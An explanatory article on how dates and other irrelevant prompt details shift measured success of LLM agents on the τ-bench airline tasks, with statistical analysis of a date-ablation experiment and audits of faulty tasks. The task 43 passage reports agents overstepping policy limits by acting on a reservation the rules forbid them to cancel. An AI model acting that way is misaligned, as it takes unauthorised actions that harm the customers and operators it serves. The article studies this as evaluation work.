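# How dates and other irrelevant prompt details change the measured performance of LLM agents

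## Surface details, and how a date gets into an agent's prompt

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching records, running code or changing a database. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes, and usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. People read that share as a measure of ability, but it can also change with surface details, which are features of the test that can vary without changing the task or its correct outcome. Examples are the date in the text that the model receives, the phrasing of an instruction and the name of a tool.

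Dates deserve particular attention because they can change without anyone editing the prompt. Some software automatically adds today's date to the model's input, so an evaluator who repeats Monday's test on Tuesday may be running a slightly different test. In one experiment, an agent did the same tasks with the date set to fifteen different years. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of the date in finer detail, but they used single-turn tests, in which a model answers one question without tools. An agent takes many steps, each depending on the ones before, so results from single-turn tests are at best weak evidence about agents.

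### An airline ticket bought 21 hours ago

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a benchmark of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, illustrate it with an airline customer who has a ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the airline cannot change the ticket, the customer wants to cancel it and book another.

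The agent plays the airline's representative. Its system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's first message, contains the airline's policy. The policy begins, "The current time is 2024-05-15 15:00:00 EST," and then gives rules on booking, baggage, changes and refunds. The two rules that decide this case are that the airline does not change flights on basic economy tickets, its cheapest class, and that a customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it.

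The agent needs tools to look anything up. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a structured request. The airline part of τ-bench has 13 tools, six of which can alter the database. The harness is the software that builds the agent's prompts, runs its tools and records its results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this software into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test. It adds that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and its harness together.

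Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. This simulated user asks for the change, and the agent calls a tool to fetch the reservation. The record shows a basic economy ticket created on 14 May at 18:00, 21 hours before the time in the policy, so the agent must refuse the change but may offer to cancel. In the run that Yao and colleagues illustrate, the simulated user then agrees to cancel instead, and the agent calls the cancellation tool.

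According to the policy, the airline's software does not check the cancellation rules, so an agent that miscounted the hours could cancel a ticket it should have left alone. The error would show up only in grading. The τ-bench grader is code that compares the final database with the one correct database that the benchmark's designers worked out in advance, and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The rest of the conversation and the order in which the agent looked things up do not affect the score.

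### Trials, averages and chance

A trial is one run of an agent on one task. The same agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, so evaluators run several trials per task. The per-trial success rate is the share of all trials that succeed. This rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is, which matters in customer service. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50%, as does one that solves each task half of the time, but only the first has tasks it can be relied on to solve.

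Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") to tell such agents apart. It is the share of tasks on which all k trials succeed. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The formula gives the fraction of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure, and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. With three successes in four trials, for example, three of the six possible pairs are free of failures, so pass^2 is 50%. Anthropic gives the simplest case: an agent with a 75% chance on every trial passes three in a row about 42% of the time.

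In the original agent tests of 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Current agents do far better, but these results show how much an agent's reliability can vary between tasks. If GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A changed surface detail can most affect the tasks in between, which the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

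Part of the variation between trials comes from how models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer's phrasing, and with it the agent's input, changed from trial to trial. Greedy decoding can make a single-turn test repeatable, but not a test in which the agent's surroundings vary.

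Studies in this field often use standard errors and p-values. The standard error estimates how far a measured score typically falls from its long-run value by chance. For an agent that passes 35% of 50 tasks, with one trial each, it is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or about 6.7 percentage points, so a three-point difference between two such runs is weak evidence of a real difference. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change being tested had no effect. Suppose ten tasks switch result after an edit to the prompt, eight of them from pass to fail. If the edit had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Most researchers call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 5%, and a small test can easily fail to meet that threshold even when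 the effect is real.

### Simulated dates and injected dates

The airline policy gives the agent a simulated current date, which stays at 15 May 2024 whenever anyone runs the test. The other records are consistent with it. In the flight database, a flight on 15 May may already have landed, while the next day's flight still has seats for sale. A new booking gets a creation time of 15:00 on 15 May 2024.

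An injected date reaches the model by another route, and the person running the test may never see it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, explains that every chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens. For open models, the list of messages is turned into that sequence by a chat template, a piece of code shipped with the model, and many templates add lines of their own. In the discussion thread *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user of Meta's Llama 3.2 found two extra lines above their four-word system prompt. One gave the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), and the other gave the current date. A Meta representative confirmed that this was intended and said that the template uses the current date unless the caller overrides it.

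The template file *chat template.jinja* uses the date supplied by the caller if there is one. Otherwise it reads the date from the computer's clock. If the surrounding software offers no clock function, it uses a fixed date, 26 July 2024. The version of a software library can therefore determine whether the date in a model's input changes every day or stays fixed.

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) show how this affects a single-turn test. They gave Llama 3.2 the same algebra question under two dates, two days apart. The question is about arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 equals 0.

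| Part of the exchange | Dated 10 February 2025 | Dated 12 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff line, added by the template | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 |
| Date line, added by the template | Today Date: 10 Feb 2025 | Today Date: 12 Feb 2025 |
| Question | Find all zeros of x² + 1 | Find all zeros of x² + 1 |
| Model's working | 1² + 1 = 2, which is not 0 | 1² + 1 = 0 |
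| Model's answer | No zeros (wrong) | x = 1 (right) |

Decoding was greedy and nothing else differed, so the date line caused the switch. This is one item, picked as an illustration, and it doesn't show how common such switches are.

Templates differ in ways that matter for agents, because an agent's harness nearly always supplies a system prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined six models:

| Model | How the template writes 14 July 2026 | Where the date comes from | When the harness supplies a system prompt |
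|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 14 Jul 2026 | Clock | Date stays |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 Jul 2026 | Caller, or else fixed at 26 Jul 2024 | Date stays |
| SmolLM3 | 14 July 2026 | Clock | Date stays, unless the prompt contains an override command |
| gpt-oss | 2026-07-14 | Clock | Date stays |
| Granite 3.3 | July 14, 2026 | Clock | Date disappears |
| Mistral Small | 2026-07-14 | Clock | Date disappears |

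With Llama 3.2's standard template, the prompt for the airline task would therefore contain two dates. Today's real date would come first, followed by a policy stating that the current time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024. With Granite or Mistral, the same harness would send only the policy's date.

With commercial models, the provider's server can add a date to the prompt after the user sends a request. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 requests with an empty system prompt and found that the model could still give the current date. The user cannot see or remove the added date.

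Users of open models objected when they noticed dates in their prompts. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared prompts from before and after an update to a model's template, found the new date lines, and reported "massive headaches". In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked for a way to turn the date off without abandoning the template function. None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues audited sets a fixed date by default.

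### When is a change irrelevant?

A change to a prompt or environment is irrelevant if the set of correct end states stays the same, apart from any matching relabelling of dates. This definition is stricter than calling a detail irrelevant if a sensible person would ignore it. Sensible people disagree about what to ignore, and in the airline task, an edit that looks harmless can easily change the right answer.

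Let S(T) be the set of correct end states of a task T, and let R be a rule that replaces each date with another, such as "add 365 days". A change that turns T into T′ is irrelevant if S(T′) = R(S(T)). When the change moves no dates in the records, R leaves every date as it is, so the condition becomes S(T′) = S(T).

The definition of a surface detail rightly does not depend on scores. When Yao and colleagues removed the whole policy from the agent's prompt, GPT-4o's success on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The airline's rules are not a surface detail, even though removing them barely changed GPT-3.5's score.

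Whether a date is a surface detail depends on what else changes with it. Take a refund rule that counts the hours since booking, and a ticket booked 21 hours ago that the agent should cancel. If the policy's clock moves forward four hours and the booking time stays the same, the ticket is 25 hours old, and the agent must refuse to cancel unless the customer has travel insurance that applies. This edit is relevant because it changes the correct end state. If every date in the task (the policy's clock, the reservation, the flight schedule, the days the simulated user mentions and the grader's answer) moves by the same amount, the ticket is still 21 hours old and the agent should still cancel it, so the shift is irrelevant however large it is.

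Shifting a date by 365 days changes its weekday. 15 May 2024 was a Wednesday, and 15 May 2025 was a Thursday. This is harmless for most tasks because none of τ-bench's airline rules depend on the day of the week. But if a customer asks for "the Friday flight", the shift makes the request refer to a different departure, and the correct end state changes in more than its dates. A shift of 364 days avoids the problem because it is exactly 52 weeks.

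**Leap days.** A ticket booked at 18:00 on 28 February 2024 is 45 hours old if the current time is set to 15:00 on 1 March, which is past the cancellation limit. If 2024 is replaced with 2023 throughout, there is no 29 February between the two dates, so the ticket is 21 hours old and the customer may cancel. Adding a fixed number of days to every date preserves intervals but can change the day and month, while rewriting the year keeps the day and month but can change intervals. A shift of 28 years preserves both for any date in this century that stays before 2100, but it puts the agent in the 2050s.

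**A paraphrase that drops a condition.** Under the full τ-bench policy, a customer with travel insurance can sometimes cancel a basic economy ticket even after 24 hours. The shortened policy in the paper's illustration omits that exception. The omission is irrelevant for a ticket that is 21 hours old, because both versions lead to the same end state. But for an insured customer who falls ill two days after booking, they lead to opposite end states. Whether a change is irrelevant therefore depends on the task, so an evaluator who rewords a policy has to check it against every task in the set.

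A sentence added to a prompt can be true and still be irrelevant. Suppose someone adds to the policy that the airline flies between 20 American cities. This is true in the fictional setting, but it doesn't change the correct outcome of any task, so it is irrelevant under the definition. A remark that most customers who cancel rebook soon afterwards is also irrelevant, even though it might well nudge an agent, or a person, towards offering a new ticket. The remark grants no permission and changes no rule, so if it causes an agent to fail a task, the failure is still due to a surface detail.

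Whether an injected date is irrelevant depends on the task. Adding today's date above the airline policy doesn't change any correct end state, because the policy explicitly states the simulated time. An agent that counted from the injected date would conclude that the ticket was years old and wrongly refuse to cancel it, which is a clear case of surface sensitivity. In a task with no simulated date, however, the injected date may be the only way for the agent to tell which day a user means when asking for a flight "tomorrow".

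All of this assumes that someone knows the correct end states, but benchmarks sometimes get them wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes faults such as past dates that make a customer's request impossible. An agent can also reach a correct outcome that the designers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. On tasks like these, a prompt edit can lower the score without making the agent any worse. The definition therefore has to refer to the outcomes that are actually correct, which the grader's list only approximates.

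### Other reasons for a changed result

When an agent passes a task under one date and fails it under another, the cause may be ordinary variation between trials rather than the date. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, tested six agent systems with two different models playing the user, keeping the tasks, starting records and agent settings the same. Average success changed by between −0.12 and +1.98 percentage points, yet between 6.6% and 13.5% of the individual verdicts changed. Some of those verdicts would have changed even with the same simulated user, because conversations vary from one trial to the next. To attribute a changed verdict to a surface detail, an evaluator needs repeated trials under each version to measure how often verdicts change when the version stays the same.

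Simulated users also make outright mistakes. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* announcement says that when the company audited its simulators, it found some that ended conversations too early and some that lacked constraints they needed. Such failures are counted against the agent.

Single-turn tests are easier to control. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 twice a day for seven days on each of three benchmarks, and the two scores for a given day always matched. Run-to-run variation therefore cannot explain the differences between days, though the provider could conceivably have changed something during the week. Researchers can rule that out too by running an open model themselves.

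Poor date arithmetic is another explanation, and it is harder to separate out. An agent that cannot count the hours from one afternoon to the next will fail the airline task in any year, so its failure is not evidence of surface sensitivity. But shifting the dates can also make the arithmetic harder. If the whole task moves forward by 17 days, the ticket dates from 31 May and the current time falls on 1 June. The interval is still 21 hours and the correct end state is the same, so the shift counts as irrelevant, yet a model that makes mistakes across month ends may now fail. A customer would suffer from that failure, but it happens because the model lacks a skill the task requires, and fixing that is different from fixing a model that gets its algebra wrong because of the date at the top of the page. Tasks that need no calendar reasoning provide cleaner evidence, which is why Sanz-Guerrero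 and colleagues checked that none of their multiple-choice questions depended on time.

Memorised test items can also look like a date effect. Sierra published τ-bench's code and data in 2024, so the training data of later models may include the tasks, along with the date 15 May 2024. A model that partly remembers the answers could do well with the original dates and worse with changed ones, because the text it saw in training has changed. Memorisation should produce the highest score on the original date and similar scores on the others, whereas sensitivity to the date string should make scores vary across all dates, with no special advantage for the original. Telling the two apart requires testing many dates, because a drop between the original and a single altered version could come from either.

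## An agent tested on the same tasks in fifteen different years

The most direct evidence on dates in agent tests comes from the τ²-bench time ablation, an experiment on GitHub that changed the simulated date in a set of customer-service tasks to see how it affected the results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the airline's representative, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer. They ran τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks five times in each of 15 date settings, for 250 trials per setting and 3,750 in total. One setting kept the benchmark's own year, 2024, and the other 14 used years from 1924 to 2124. No one seems to have published a replication.

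Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 58% of trials with the original dates and in 65.7% on average across the 14 shifted years. The largest gap was between 2024 and 2029:

| Measure | 2024 (original) | 2029 (shifted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, out of 250 | 145 | 174 | +29 |
| Per-trial success rate | 58.0% | 69.6% | +11.6 points |
| Tasks passed in all five trials, out of 50 | 17 | 28 | +11 |
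| pass^5 | 34% | 56% | +22 points |
| Successful trials on all other tasks | 60 of 165 (36%) | 34 of 110 (31%) | −5 points |

Pass^5 rose from 34% to 56% with a change that should make no difference to an airline's refund rules, but much of the rise's apparent size comes from the measure.

### Why pass^5 moves more than the per-trial rate

With exactly five trials per task, one failed trial lowers the per-trial rate by 0.4 points but can lower pass^5 by 2 points, because pass^5 counts a task only if all five trials succeed.

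If an agent passes a task with probability p on every trial, it passes five in a row with probability p^5, a measure called pass^5. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises pass^5 from 0.33 to 0.59, so a gain of 10 points becomes a gain of 26. On tasks that the agent usually fails, the gain shrinks instead. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 raises pass^5 from 0.0003 to 0.0024, a gain of about 0.2 points. A small change in p produces a larger change in pass^5 only when p is above about 0.67.

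The agent's 58% average in 2024 lies below that point. But like GPT-4o in the original tests, the agent passed some tasks nearly every time. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^5 would have been about 7%, not 34%. On the tasks it nearly always passed, a slight change in reliability has a large effect on pass^5. The 22-point and 11.6-point differences come from the same 500 trials, and the 11.6-point difference is the better guide to how much the agent's results changed.

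### Fourteen comparisons with one baseline

One way to test whether the differences are due to chance is to compare each shifted year with 2024. For 2029, the comparison is between 174 and 145 successes out of 250, and a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of 0.007, the smallest of the 14. On its own, this result would easily meet the usual 5% threshold.

However, if the date had no effect and the 14 comparisons were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 5% about half of the time (1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It raises the smallest p-value from 0.007 to about 0.10, so by this standard no shifted year differs significantly from 2024.

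The comparisons aren't independent either, because they all use the same 250 trials from 2024 as the baseline. If the agent happened to do badly in those trials, every shifted year would look better by comparison, so several years beating the baseline would not be separate evidence of an effect. Dunnett's correction, designed for comparisons that share a baseline, is a little less strict than Bonferroni's, but the result for 2029 would still just miss the threshold.

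A better test compares 2024 with all the shifted years combined. The difference between 58.0% of 250 trials and 65.7% of 3,500 has a p-value of about 0.014. This is only one test, but someone would choose it after seeing the results, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference.

These calculations may understate the evidence because they assume that all 250 trials in a setting have the same chance of success. The same 50 tasks recur in every setting, and many of them almost always pass or almost always fail, so they add very little chance variation. Assuming equal chances gives the 2024 score a standard error of 3.1 points. If each task has its own success rate, the counts in the table imply a standard error of at most about 2.7 points for 2024 and 2.1 for 2029. The p-value for 2029 then drops below 0.001, or to about 0.01 after the Bonferroni correction.

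Repeated runs support the smaller figures. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and ran 18 models three times each on its 50 airline tasks. The standard deviation of a model's score between runs ranged from 1.2 to 6.4 points. For three models that scored close to 50%, it was 2.3, 3.1 and 6.4 points, compared with the 7 points that the simple formula predicts.

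Chance is therefore a weaker explanation than the corrected figure of 0.10 suggests, at least for these 50 tasks. The agent might not do better with shifted dates on a new set of airline tasks, since a few unusual tasks could account for much of the gap. A low p-value is also only evidence that the settings differed in some way, not that the date caused the difference.

### The original year against all the others

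Scores differ between the original data and the shifted data, but they differ little among the 14 shifted years. The 2029 score was 3.9 points above the average for the shifted years, and each year's score has a standard error of about 3 points by the simple formula. If the agent did equally well in all 14 years, the chance of at least one score that far above the average would be about three in four, or about one in three with the smaller standard error. There is therefore no reason to think that the agent performs especially well with 2029 dates.

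One low score and 14 similar higher ones is an odd pattern. Memorisation would have made the original year the highest-scoring one, and sensitivity to the date string would have scattered the scores across all 15 settings.

A difference between the runs other than the date would also produce that pattern. Only the original setting can run on the benchmark's own files, while the other 14 need files modified by the date-changing code. If that code altered anything besides the dates, all the shifted years would share the alteration. The pattern would also appear if the baseline came from a slightly different version of the benchmark, or was run on a day when one of the providers had problems.

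Running more trials in each setting cannot rule this out. If one of the 15 settings was unusual for a reason unrelated to dates, the chance that it would be the original one is 1 in 15, or about 7%, whether the agent attempts each task five times or five hundred times.

Scores from elsewhere also raise the possibility that the baseline was low. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, a page that collects published results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 70.0%, about as high as the ablation's best shifted year. The page does not describe the set-up, so the gap between that score and the baseline may come from a different prompt or harness. Differences of several points between set-ups are common. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations, reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on the same 50 tasks with one trial each, compared with 62.5% on the benchmark's leaderboard. The standard error of the 58.0%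 is 7.1 points, so this 4.5-point gap may be due to chance.

### Task 32

The difference in results on task 32 is very hard to attribute to luck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the task in all five trials with the original dates but passed it in all 70 trials with the dates shifted to other years.

If five failures were spread at random over 75 trials, the chance of all five falling in 2024 would be about 1 in 17 million. The chance is still only about 1 in 23,000 after allowing for the 50 tasks and 15 settings in which such a pattern could have appeared. Something about the original setting made the agent, or the simulated customer, act differently on this task.

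Task 32 accounts for 2.0 points of the 7.7-point gap between 2024 and the shifted average. Without it, the success rates are 59.2% for 2024 and 65.0% for the shifted years, and the p-value from the simple test of 2024 against all shifted years rises from 0.014 to about 0.07.

The task is also faulty. Yano and colleagues list it among the tasks that they had to repair, because the customer's instructions did not specify how to pay or how to receive a refund. In such a task the agent has to pick, say, one of the customer's payment cards, and it passes if its pick matches the one in the benchmark's reference solution. Yano and colleagues point out that a match of this kind is a matter of chance and reveals nothing about the model's capability. (Their task numbers appear to be the same as the ablation's, since the task 7 that they found broken is one that the agent failed in every year.)

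Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have passed all 70 trials in the shifted years because it handled the payment in the one way the grader accepted, and failed in 2024 because it chose another way that a real customer might have liked just as much. If so, task 32 is good evidence that something in the setting can completely change an agent's behaviour, but no evidence that the agent worked better in one year than in another. A log of the five failed trials would settle the question by showing which payment method the agent chose and whether any other action was wrong.

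In task 7, the customer asks for the total cost of their upcoming flights, and the answer key wrongly includes flights they have already cancelled. Yano and colleagues corrected the total to $708. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer key in τ²-bench that expects $1,628 where $708 is right, apparently the same mistake. The agent failed task 7 in all 15 settings, so the wrong key lowered every year's score equally. An open choice, as in task 32, is a bigger problem for an experiment on surface details because a harmless change in the agent's habits can turn a failure into a pass.

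### What the date shift broke

Task 21, by contrast, fails in shifted years because flights it depends on are missing from the database after the shift. The agent cannot book those flights, so it cannot reach the original task's correct end state. The shift therefore does not meet the definition of an irrelevant change, and the failure provides no evidence either way about sensitivity to dates.

Another fault in the runs set in 1924 was that the agent sometimes mixed up its dates. About half of the mix-ups came from the tool descriptions, the part of the prompt that explains how to call each tool. The example dates in these descriptions had not been shifted, so they were a century later than the year of the run. An agent that copies the date format from an example might also copy the year. The remaining mix-ups could still be a reaction to the unusual year.

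Both faults should lower the agent's scores in the shifted years, and Task 21 alone can lower a shifted year's score by up to 2 points. Yet the agent scored higher in those years. This seems to support a real effect, because fixing the faults would widen the gap.

But broken data can also raise an agent's score. According to *Veritas* (2026), which tested graders for agent tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database in 24 of the τ²-bench airline tasks, nearly half of the total. In most of these, the agent should refuse something or only give information. If a fault in the shifted data keeps the agent from finding a flight or completing a change, the agent is more likely to leave the database unchanged, which is the correct outcome in those 24 tasks.

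Task 43 is one of these. SASY, which makes software that enforces rules on agents, describes it on a demonstration page titled *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*. A customer asks to cancel a basic economy reservation that the rules do not allow the agent to cancel. The agent has also seen the customer's business-class reservation, to which a different rule applies. It must not confuse the two reservations, and it must refuse the request and change nothing.

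SASY ran Claude Opus 4.5 five times on each of five tasks that require a refusal, using the standard set-up. The model passed 17 of the 25 trials but failed all five on task 43. The task is solvable, because the agent passed it every time when a second copy of the model checked each proposed tool call against the conversation. Without that check, a strong agent tends to do too much. Anything that made an agent slightly more hesitant would help on this task, whether it was the year in the prompt or a search that returned no flights.

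In such tasks, a single wrong action can make the agent fail. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated actions that change a database from those that only read it, and looked for the points at which agents deviated from the successful path. On the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, each additional deviation in a database-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92%. An agent that cancels a reservation it should have left alone usually fails the task, even if it handles the rest of the conversation well.

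### Faulty airline tasks in τ-bench and τ²-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon also compiled the best-known list of faults in the original airline tasks. It covers 24 of the 50 tasks, which Princeton University flags on its leaderboard. Removing those tasks raises the best success rate among 13 agents from 58.8% to 83.1%.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked the same tasks before they knew of Amazon's list. They looked for tasks that nearly all agents failed, or that better agents failed more often, and then read the logs. They found 25 faulty tasks, 20 of which were also on Amazon's list:

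| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the airline's policy | 9 | The key expects the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it must not cancel |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer does not say which reservation to cancel |
| The database or grader contains an error | 8 | The task asks the agent to cancel a reservation whose date has already passed |

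Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of the rise comes from the method itself, because the search began with tasks that nearly all the agents failed. But the answer keys were wrong or arbitrary, which no improvement in the agents could have fixed.

The two teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models look for faults in the tasks. The models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including many that the human reviewers considered sound. Even with the full log and the policy, it can be hard to decide whether the agent made a mistake or the benchmark is faulty.

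Some of the faults involve dates. In two tasks, the reservation that the agent should cancel is already in the past, and in a third, the flight date in the reservation conflicts with the one in the flight database. Moving every date by the same amount doesn't fix these faults, because a past flight remains in the past. But moving only some of the dates could make an impossible task possible, or the reverse, which would change the score for a reason unrelated to how the agent reads a year.

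Many of these faults carried over into τ²-bench. Sierra's documentation, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 corrections to tasks in three domains, including airline, and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra released the corrected tasks in March 2026, after the time ablation was run, so the agent in the ablation worked on uncorrected tasks.

The corrections were also incomplete. Yano and colleagues found six airline tasks that were still faulty in October 2026: 7, 29, 32, 33, 39 and 44. Four of them don't specify the method of payment or refund. Task 44 has the worst answer key, which includes a seven-and-a-half-hour journey for a customer who wants to travel for at most three hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its trials on the unrepaired English versions of the six tasks and 77.8% on the repaired versions, even though those were in Japanese.

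Of the tasks that matter most to the ablation, 7 and 32 are on this list, while 21 and 43 are not. Their absence is some evidence that 21 and 43 are sound, but Yano and colleagues ran a single model three times per task and concentrated on the tasks it failed at least twice, so they could have missed a faulty task that the model happened to pass. For task 43, SASY's result also shows that an agent can reach the expected outcome. Task 21 seems sound until the shift removes its flights. The original τ-bench also has a faulty task 21, in which a tool for cabin upgrades changes only the price, but the two versions appear to number their tasks differently, so this is probably another task.

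### The controls that would settle it

The ablation lacks two inexpensive controls. One is a repeated baseline, a second run with the original files. The other is a zero-shift control, in which the benchmark goes through the date-changing code with a shift of zero days. In combination they would separate the main explanations:

| Original files, second run | Zero-shift control | Most likely explanation |
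|---|---|---|
| About 58% | About 58% | The year matters, or something that changes only when the dates move |
| About 58% | About 66% | The date-changing code alters more than the dates |
| About 66% | About 66% | The first baseline run was unlucky or differed in some other way |

Five more trials per task would bring the baseline to 500 trials and, by the simple formula, cut its standard error from 3.1 points to 2.2. The new trials should alternate with trials in a few of the shifted years, so that any change at the model providers affects both groups equally.

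Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, another benchmark for agents with tools, 23 times with the same set-up, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. That range is wider than the gap between the 2024 and 2029 scores. However, LiveMCPBench uses a language model as its grader, which adds variation that the code-based grader of τ²-bench avoids.

The zero shift in the first row of the table would not catch every fault. It moves no flights, so it can't show that a longer shift loses some. It also can't show that the dates in the tool descriptions' examples are out of place, because those dates are in 2024 and so are the unshifted dates elsewhere. Finding such faults requires searching the shifted files for leftover dates and confirming that every task's reference solution still works in every year.

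A much smaller first step would be to run task 32 ten more times with the original files and ten times with a zero shift. If the agent now passes with the original files, the five failures were specific to the first baseline run, and the best evidence for a date effect disappears. If it fails with those files but passes with a zero shift, the date-changing code is responsible. The date would become the leading explanation only if the agent fails in both conditions and passes again when the year changes. The logs could then be checked to see whether the agent had done anything worse than choose a different payment method.

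## Changed answers behind a stable score: the injected date in standard benchmarks

The agent experiment could not separate the effect of the date from chance or from faults in the shifted files. Single-turn tests can when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The two 2026 studies of injected dates took this approach, and neither tested agents.

### Nine models under every date of 2024

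In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported results for nine open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added a line giving the current date to the system prompt and ran each test once with each date of 2024. All nine models received the same line, even those, such as Qwen3, whose own chat template adds no date. The study therefore measures sensitivity to one standard date line, which may differ from the line a model receives in normal use.

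Three of the six datasets are multiple choice: MMLU (school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). In the others, the model writes out its answer. GSM8K consists of maths word problems, HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and WMT asks for translations from English. The main measure is the best-to-worst range, the gap between a model's highest and lowest score over all the dates:

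| Benchmark | Average range over nine models | Smallest range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 points | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 2.3 points | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | 3.8 points | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | 4.8 points | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | 7.75 points | 3.0 | 14.4 |

The three multiple-choice ranges averaged 2.5 points. On translation, the average range was 1.5 to 1.9 BLEU points, depending on the target language. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

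For multiple choice, the team read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without random sampling. For written answers, they sampled from each model at its default temperature with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Repeating a date reproduced the output exactly, which shows that the date caused the differences.

However, a fixed seed doesn't remove chance from a comparison between two dates. Once a new date changes a single token, the model continues from a different text, and the same random draws pick different words. A new date can therefore act partly like a new seed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Running several seeds under one date would show how much of the 7.75-point range on GSM8K is ordinary sampling variation.

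In the team's week-long test of GPT-5.1, where the provider's server added the date, scores varied by up to 4 points, on GPQA.

### Fewer questions than the appendix lists

A score moves in steps of one question, so the size of a range can show how many questions the test contained. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, all nine ranges are multiples of 1/164. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, six of the nine are multiples of 1/198.

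The same check gives a surprising result for GSM8K. An appendix to the study lists 1,319 questions, but eight of the nine ranges are multiples of 1/132. For example, 9.85 points is 13 questions out of 132. Out of 1,319 questions, it would be 130, and the other seven ranges would also have to be multiples of ten questions, which is very unlikely by chance. For MMLU, the appendix lists 14,042 questions, but seven of the nine ranges are multiples of 1/285. When the team repeated the test with five worked examples in each prompt, all nine ranges were multiples of 1/285.

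Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore appear to have used about a tenth of GSM8K and a fiftieth of MMLU, and scores on smaller tests vary more. If the same share of questions switched in random directions on the full sets, the ranges would shrink by the square root of the increase in questions. The average GSM8K range would fall from 7.75 points to about 2.5, and the MMLU range from 2.3 points to about 0.3.

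### What a best-to-worst range measures

The best and worst dates of a year are by definition exceptional, and the more dates a study includes, the further apart they will be. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation*, worked out how far. They wanted to recover the standard deviation from medical trials that reported only the lowest and highest values. For independent values that follow a normal distribution, their method gives these expected ranges:

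| Number of values | Expected range, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 2.7 |
| 27 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 365 | 5.9 |

The first row is the typical gap between two ordinary days. By this calculation, the range over a year is about five times as wide.

In the study, the smaller Llama 3.1's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.78% of their mean, or about 0.52 points, since the model scores about 67%. Its scores ranged over 2.11 points during the year, which is about four standard deviations rather than six. Neighbouring dates share most of their text, so the year may contain far fewer than 366 independent draws. The scores also move in coarse steps of about a third of a point.

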